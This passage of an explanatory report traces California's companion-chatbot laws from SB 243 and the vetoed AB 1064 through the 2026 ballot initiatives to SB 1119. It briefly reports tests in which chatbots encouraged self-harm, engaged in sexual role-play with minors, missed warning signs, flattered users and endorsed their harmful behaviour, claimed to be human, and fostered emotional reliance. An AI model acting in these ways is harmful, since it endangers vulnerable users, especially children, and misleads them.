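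In their main arguments, opponents criticized the bill's wording and likely effects and did not dispute the test results. Neither CCIA's August letter nor the argument that Assembly staff quoted in September mentions the assessments.

### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 also regulates companion chatbots, but mostly by requiring companies to follow certain procedures. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the final text of AB 1064.

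| Subject | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled, and must always tell users they know are minors | No requirement |
| Reminders | At least every three hours, known minors get a notice to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | No requirement |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing such content, and must refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or suicidal ideation |
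| Sexual content | For known minors, operators must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably engage in erotic or sexually explicit interactions |
| Drugs, violence, disordered eating, unsupervised therapy | No specific rule | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage the first three or offer the last |
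| Reporting | From July 1, 2027, operators report each year on their protocols and number of crisis referrals | No requirement |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, and harmed children can sue for actual and punitive damages |

Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. SB 243 was broader than AB 1064 in that its disclosure and suicide rules also protect adults. Unlike AB 1064, it also gives an injured user a minimum payment.

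For children, however, SB 243 is much weaker. Its rule on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement, but does not clearly cover written or spoken role-play, which Common Sense's testers had found on Character.AI. The extra protections apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so a child who enters a false birthdate may not get them. AB 1064 would have had the same weakness only until 2027, when its stricter age rule was due to take effect.

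The reports will also be of limited use for measuring safety. Operators must count the crisis referrals they issue, but not the conversations in which the chatbot failed to give a needed referral. A low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the chatbot often missed the signs. Torney's 1-in-5 estimate for Meta AI was an attempt to measure such failures.

SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot is close to the one in the August version of AB 1064. Both depend on humanlike responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. In August CCIA warned that AB 1064's definition might cover effectively all chatbots, but by September it was calling SB 243 the more reasonable and tailored bill. CCIA could evidently tolerate a broad definition when the duties attached to it were light. TechNet was more consistent and objected that both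 bills covered general-purpose chatbots. It also complained that under SB 243 a company could be sued over a glitch that delayed a three-hour reminder.

### Why Common Sense withdrew its support for SB 243

Common Sense, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 a few days before the final votes in September, according to letters that Lima-Strong obtained. The groups acted after Padilla weakened the bill.

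The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) shows that Padilla had limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and some video game chatbots. In its letter, the Tech Oversight Project objected to all of these changes and to the delay in reporting until 2027, and argued that the bill would now give parents "a false sense of protection". The pediatricians made a similar argument. Steyer called what had happened to SB 243 "very disappointing" and said that AB 1064 was "the bill that matters".

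Padilla defended the compromise by arguing that a bill would protect no one unless the legislature passed it and the governor signed it. He said he had worked closely with Newsom's office, and two people familiar with the discussions told Lima-Strong that the office had been consulted on the latest amendments. CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and wanted Newsom to sign both.

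### The veto and the reactions

On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and, hours later, vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, he wrote that he strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal and called the interactions she wanted to prevent "abhorrent". But he objected that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents had to learn how to use AI safely and judge its output critically, and that they could not do that if the state kept them from using it.

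Newsom reached the same conclusion as the industry but did not give the reasoning behind it. He did not explain which part of the bill would produce a ban or discuss the definition, the penalties or the First Amendment. He first said that a ban might result, then reasoned as if it would.

Newsom did not mention Common Sense, Stanford or the assessments. He referred to "a handful of disturbing instances" that had been reported. The assessments were meant to show that disturbing chatbot responses were easy to produce and not confined to a few cases, but Newsom neither accepted nor rejected that claim.

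He overstated SB 243 when he wrote that it required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures against two kinds of such material. The following year, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of Padilla's next chatbot bill, repeated his description.

Newsom ended by promising to work with the legislature in 2026 on a bill that would build on SB 243 and make young people's use of AI safe and age-appropriate. The legislature did not override the veto, even though both houses had passed AB 1064 with more than the two-thirds majority needed to do so.

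TechNet thanked Newsom and said the bill had threatened students' access to learning tools and even to potentially life-saving medical treatments. Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with the technology companies over families who had lost children (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Padilla said SB 243 would become the basis for further regulation. OpenAI praised the new law, but Steyer told the Associated Press that it was "basically a Nothing Burger".

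Steyer also said that Newsom had "clearly" been under tremendous industry pressure to veto AB 1064. In the Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *CA*, Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California called AB 1064 the bill the industry most wanted to kill that year. The order of events is consistent with their view that lobbying caused the veto. The industry warned for months that the bill would amount to a ban, and Newsom then gave that as his reason for vetoing it.

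He may also have found the argument convincing. He had already shown caution about such laws in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill. The industry's lobbying did not always succeed. It failed to stop AB 1064 in the legislature, and in the same session Newsom signed a Bauer-Kahan bill that requires warning labels on social media. Neither Steyer nor Haworth offered direct evidence that the spending had changed his decision.

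Common Sense promised to revise the bill that fall and try again in 2026. Danny Weiss, its chief advocacy officer, told Axios that the group first needed to understand the governor's concerns better, because it believed the bill had already set very strict limits. Newsom's office did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

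## From a ballot measure to a new chatbot law, October 2025 to December 2026

On October 22, 2025, nine days after the veto, Common Sense filed a ballot initiative. In California, a group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, and the governor cannot veto it if it passes.

### Three initiatives

Common Sense called its proposal the California Kids AI Safety Act. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate*, it would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day, and required consent before companies sold or shared minors' data. It would also have set statutory damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media. CalMatters reported that the chatbots off limits to minors included any capable of sexually explicit talk. The initiative kept AB 1064's central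 idea, that a child's access should depend on what a chatbot can do, but went well beyond companion chatbots by adding rules on phones and social media.

OpenAI filed a rival initiative on December 5. It largely repeated SB 243, which was already law, including the suicide protocol and the reports to the state. Each initiative provided that if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect, so OpenAI's could have cancelled Common Sense's even if a majority had voted for it. Critics called the filing manipulative.

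On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text and that OpenAI fully supported it. The act would have required age assurance, parental controls, annual risk assessments and independent audits. Companies would also have had to guard against content promoting self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexually explicit acts, and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence, simulating romance with children or passing as human.

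The merged measure went further in some ways than AB 1064's final text, which did not require audits or risk assessments or prohibit emotional attachment. But it no longer kept minors off chatbots capable of explicit talk, and it dropped the school phone ban. The announcement mentions enforcement only by the attorney general, while AB 1064 would also have let harmed children sue. Common Sense still said that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", although its measure would have let minors use them under strict limits.

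OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. The company's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the partnership appealed to the company because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted Common Sense. Steyer cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections and said he would use whatever strategy got them into law.

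CalMatters described the measure as a constitutional amendment, which needed 874,641 signatures, and Padilla objected to it for that reason. Ballotpedia lists it as an ordinary statute, which needed 546,651. It was much more likely a statute, because it would have let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote with the governor's signature, and California's legislature cannot change the constitution without voter approval.

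### Why the campaign stopped

Two of Common Sense's former allies, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure. They warned that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that it defined harm too narrowly. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that, according to the letter, the definition of "severe harms" left out mental and emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. If so, the omission was serious, because emotional dependence was central to Common Sense's own case against companion chatbots.

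John Bennett, who directs CITED, also objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI, and that the two-thirds requirement would make the law difficult or impossible to strengthen. "Impossible" was too strong, since AB 1064 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds. Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the specific objections.

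The backers halted the campaign, but the exact date is unclear. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing, reports the decision without a date. It also mentions a March 18 open letter in which a wider coalition criticized both the measure and the way it was proposed. By April 14, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) was already describing the initiatives as proposals that "would have limited" the legislature's role. The state had recommended submitting signatures by April 17, so the backers would have had to choose between the ballot and the legislature at about that time.

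The Assembly analysis implies but does not state that the criticism led them to stop. They also needed the ballot measure less by then, because legislators had introduced bills based on it.

### The November assessment

On November 20, 2025, between the first two filings, Common Sense and Brainstorm published an assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as mental health support for teenagers. Testers posed as teenagers with symptoms of conditions such as anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. They tried single messages and longer conversations.

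The chatbots had become better at responding to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They did much worse in long conversations, where they often missed warning signs that testers revealed gradually. Common Sense concluded that teenagers should not rely on any of the four for mental health support.

The Meta AI tests in August had begun to extend the evidence from companion apps to general-purpose chatbots, and this assessment added the products that opponents of AB 1064 had said students would lose. But it covered only mental health conversations. A chatbot that misses the signs of an eating disorder may still be a good algebra tutor, so the results support rules about mental health conversations better than they support an age limit for the whole product.

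The assessment had little visible influence on the initiative or the 2026 bills. The January announcement refers to "proven, well-documented risks" but does not cite the assessment. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee for an April 20 hearing, quotes a letter of support from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.AI that mentions an investigation by Common Sense and Brainstorm. The letter does not specify which investigation, but its summary mentions inappropriate content as well as mental health, which fits the spring companion tests at least as well as the November ones.

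The July analysis cites neither assessment. It relies on research by Stanford computer scientists unconnected to these tests, who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. Staff also used news coverage, lawsuits and a letter from 42 state attorneys general about conversations that parents had reported.

### How SB 1119 passed

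Padilla introduced SB 1119 in the Senate, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried a matching bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. Both bills built on the framework in Common Sense and OpenAI's merged initiative, though neither organization sponsored them. Common Sense was not listed as a supporter in April but was by July.

The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39-0. AB 2023 passed the Assembly, but on August 30 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Padilla's request (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). It went no further because the session was ending and SB 1119, which Wicks and Bauer-Kahan coauthored, covered the same issues. The Assembly passed SB 1119 on August 31.

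Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with 12 others on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

### What the law requires

CalMatters (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which differs considerably from the version in the July analysis. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Assembly staff wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet that definition. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

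An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. To determine age, it relies first on a signal from the user's device or app store, which a parent can set up. A child can't get around this by typing a false birthdate into the chatbot, but the signal is only as accurate as the age entered on the device.

If the operator admits children, it must apply these default settings, which only a parent can change:

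- **Time:** A child can chat for one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. The limits do not stop a child from moving to another company's chatbot.
- **Notifications:** The chatbot cannot send push notifications.
- **Memory:** The chatbot cannot use past conversations in new ones. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from reviving high-risk topics. Common Sense had found this problem in Meta AI.

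Under the enacted text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. It can therefore comply without telling the parent, although Lecher wrote that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

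Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must summarize any evaluations of physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms, and explain the methods used. The July version would also have required an annual estimate of how likely each harm was, based on data from actual use. The enacted text omits this requirement, so companies still have no explicit duty to work out how often children encounter harmful replies.

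Independent audits start by January 1, 2029, and recur every two years. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. An operator must post a high-level summary of each audit and send a fuller one to the attorney general. The attorney general can obtain the audit report itself only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Lawmakers removed earlier provisions for researchers to study audit data and for the attorney general to publish annual findings. Outside testers will therefore remain an important source of public evidence about particular chatbots.

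A company that excludes minors avoids most of these duties, though it must still check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025, after several families sued it, that it would exclude users under 18. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly to preserve teenagers' access to chatbots, but SB 1119 still allows companies to end that access.

### From prohibitions to preventive measures

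SB 1119 allows children access, which AB 1064 would have denied, but requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a longer list of behaviors. That list includes most of the six behaviors in AB 1064, in some form.

| AB 1064: no access if the chatbot could foreseeably do this | SB 1119: operators must take reasonable measures against this |
|---|---|
| Encourage self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Encouraging the same behaviors, except that violence comes under harm to others |
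| Offer unsupervised therapy or discourage a child from seeking help | Trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device, or discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns |
| Encourage harm to others or illegal activity | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm to others, with no general rule on illegal activity |
| Engage in erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material, or simulating romantic interest in the child |
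| Put validation above accuracy or the child's safety | Using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Optimize engagement in a way that overrides the other safeguards | Discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging emotional reliance |

The rule on sexual content covers less in one respect, because obscenity is a narrower legal category than sexually explicit material. The ban on simulated romance partly makes up for this. The flattery rule does not require a chatbot to put accuracy first, so it avoids the problem opponents had raised about Santa.

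SB 1119 also addresses two of the assessments' main complaints that AB 1064's final text left out. Operators must take measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or to have emotions. They must also act against emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship with the child.

This change affects what a test like Common Sense's could prove. One well-documented harmful reply might have been enough to show that an operator broke the law under AB 1064, but it is not enough by itself under SB 1119, because reasonable measures can sometimes fail. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if testers got such replies easily and repeatedly, or if the company had received their findings and done nothing. SB 1119 requires operators to accept incident reports from outsiders, which could help show what a company knew.

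### Penalties and lawsuits

Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If one violation affected 1,000 children, the penalty could reach $5 million for negligence or $15 million for intent, compared with a possible $25 million under AB 1064. But SB 1119 lets both the attorney general and certain local prosecutors sue.

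A child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue under this law over failures in crisis response, default settings and the preventive measures in the table, but not over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment. A purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Lawmakers removed an explicit right to punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Families can still bring claims under other laws.

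SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors. The repeal has no delayed date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement protections begin. During those months, it appears that neither law would require operators to give minors break reminders or take measures against sexually explicit images. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

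### Who got what they wanted

*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) announced the company's support on August 31, the day of the final vote. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens two weeks earlier, with some of the protections the bill required. O'Leary praised lawmakers for trying to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature. The July version would have required deletion of children's chats within 48 hours unless a parent consented to memory, so the exception for older teenagers was a substantial gain for OpenAI. She also wanted to "improve key provisions" during implementation.

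Three days before the vote, lawmakers narrowed when families could sue, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and there is no public evidence that Altman obtained the change.

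In April, CalChamber's coalition called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The coalition objected to the standard for psychological harm, the annual audits and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it considered subjective. Lawmakers kept the psychological harm standard but made the audits less frequent and replaced the sycophancy ban with the rule on flattery. The American Innovators Network had complained about costs for startups, which the revenue exemption from audits partly addressed. TechNet argued that fixed time limits made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork, but lawmakers kept the limits.

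Some children's advocates thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed it in April because it did not prohibit companies from emotionally manipulating children into returning to their chatbots. By July the institute had offered to support the bill if lawmakers added parts of a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. A California teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. Lawmakers later added the rules on romance, special relationships and emotional reliance, but did not ban simulated friendship.

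The First Amendment questions the industry raised about AB 1064 also apply to SB 1119. Assembly staff argued that the state can restrict AI when its output is not a person's own expression, but acknowledged that courts were only beginning to consider the issue. In the Setzer case, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defense at an early stage. The parties then settled, so the case produced no appeals court ruling to guide California. SB 1119 has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, such as the limit on flattery.
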